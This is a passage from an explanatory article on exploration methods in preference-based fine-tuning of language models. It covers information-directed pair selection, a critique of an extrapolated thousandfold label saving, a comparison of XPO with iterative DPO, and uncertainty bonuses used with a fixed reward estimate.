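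| Information-directed | Current policy | Updated after every 64 labels | The pair of 16 with the most uncertain outcome |

All four trained the policy with a form of reinforcement learning that raises a response's probability if the reward model expects it to beat the other response in the pair. Such online training tends to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. They also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with the online algorithm that used a reward model.

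The information-directed algorithm measures uncertainty with 100 additional small reward predictors that share the main model's internal representation. Each combines a fixed random network with one trained on the labels. After training, their predictions are similar for responses like those already labelled, but still differ for unfamiliar ones because of the random networks. Together, the predictors increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

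For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Every predictor estimates the probability that the first response in each pair would win, and the pair whose estimates have the largest variance across predictors goes to the labeller. In the running example, suppose half the predictors score A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, and the other half at 0, 1 and −1. All of them estimate a 73 per cent chance that B beats A, so the variance is zero. For C against A, half estimate 88 per cent and half estimate 27 per cent, so the variance is 0.09.

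In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.". The pair with the lowest is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would provide almost no information because both responses give the same answer.

The information-directed algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

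The tenfold figure combines two gains. The first comes from moving from the offline to the online algorithm, which samples responses from the current policy and uses them to update the reward estimate. The second comes from moving from the online to the information-directed algorithm, which chooses pairs deliberately. This second step also gives the reward model a more complex final layer, although that layer did not improve the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous, but they plot the separate gains without giving numbers for them, so a developer can't expect a tenfold gain from exploration alone.

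The paper's best-known result, a thousandfold reduction in labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, to the win rates of the offline and information-directed algorithms. The fitted information-directed curve reaches the same win rate at a million labels as the offline curve reaches at a billion. No run used more than 200,000 labels, so the comparison extends the offline curve to at least 5,000 times as many labels as any run used.

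The labeller was also a model with fixed preferences. Real people disagree and change their minds, so an algorithm that selects uncertain comparisons may use some of its labels on questions that have no stable answer. Details needed to reproduce the results were deliberately left out of the paper.

This method's exploration is also more limited than XPO's, because it chooses among responses the policy already writes and does not make the policy write unfamiliar ones. Choosing the most uncertain pair from 16 responses can show the labeller a rare response like C about eight times as often as choosing a pair at random, but a response with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never be sampled.

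### Mixed results for exploration bonuses

The evidence for bonuses in the DPO loss is much weaker. In a three-round test from 2024, Rashidinejad and Tian, who proposed POWER-DL, found no advantage for XPO over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and a disadvantage on Arena-Hard. Here are their results beside those of the other three-round comparisons:

| Source | Measure | Iterative DPO (%) | XPO (%) |
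|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Arena-Hard | 38.8 | 35.7 |
| *General Exploratory Bonus*, Mistral | Held-out prompts | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| *General Exploratory Bonus*, Llama | Held-out prompts | 73.1 | 72.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 |

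XPO leads in four rows, trails in two and ties in one. Every difference is within the three to four points that Xie and colleagues attribute to random seeds. The DEPO paper's figures for DPO and XPO are almost identical to those of Chen and colleagues, so they add little independent evidence.

The effect may be small partly because these tests did not need much exploration. An instruction-tuned model often gives a good response to an ordinary chat prompt within a few attempts. Three rounds also leave little time for an optimistic guess to help, since the first round's labels have to correct the guess before later rounds can use the correction.

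### Uncertainty bonuses with a fixed estimate

Optimism works because a wrong guess leads to a label that corrects it, but this correction can't happen if the developer never refits the reward estimate. Suppose the fixed estimate gives C a score of 0, and the developer adds 2 because C is unfamiliar. If C's true reward is also 0, the bonus does the same harm as an estimate that overrates C by 2, which at β = 0.2 lowers the true J from 0.55 to −0.45. Refitting the estimate would end this loss once people had judged C a few times. If the estimate stays fixed, C remains as uncertain as before however often the policy samples it, so the developer never has a reason to withdraw the bonus.

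Similarly, choosing pairs by variance can identify the comparison that would most improve the 100 predictors, but they improve only if someone labels it. With a fixed estimate, disagreement between predictors is more useful as a reason for caution, as in the pessimistic methods.

In most of the experiments in this section, the labeller was a frozen reward model whose preferences were the target. Its rankings therefore counted as new labels, even though the model itself did not change, and the policy or a second reward model could learn from them.

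A bonus can still help with a fixed estimate by encouraging the policy to search for high scores. That may be all the developer needs if the scores are reliable, as when a checker can confirm a rare correct solution as soon as the policy finds it. The GEB researchers tested this on about 12,000 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in two attempts, using an answer checker to rank the solutions. Across three benchmarks, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on an average of 56.9 per cent of problems after DPO, and on 61.9 to 62.8 per cent after the three versions of GEB. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain when they ranked programs by the number of tests passed. DEPO solved 18.8 per cent of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5 per cent for iterative DPO.
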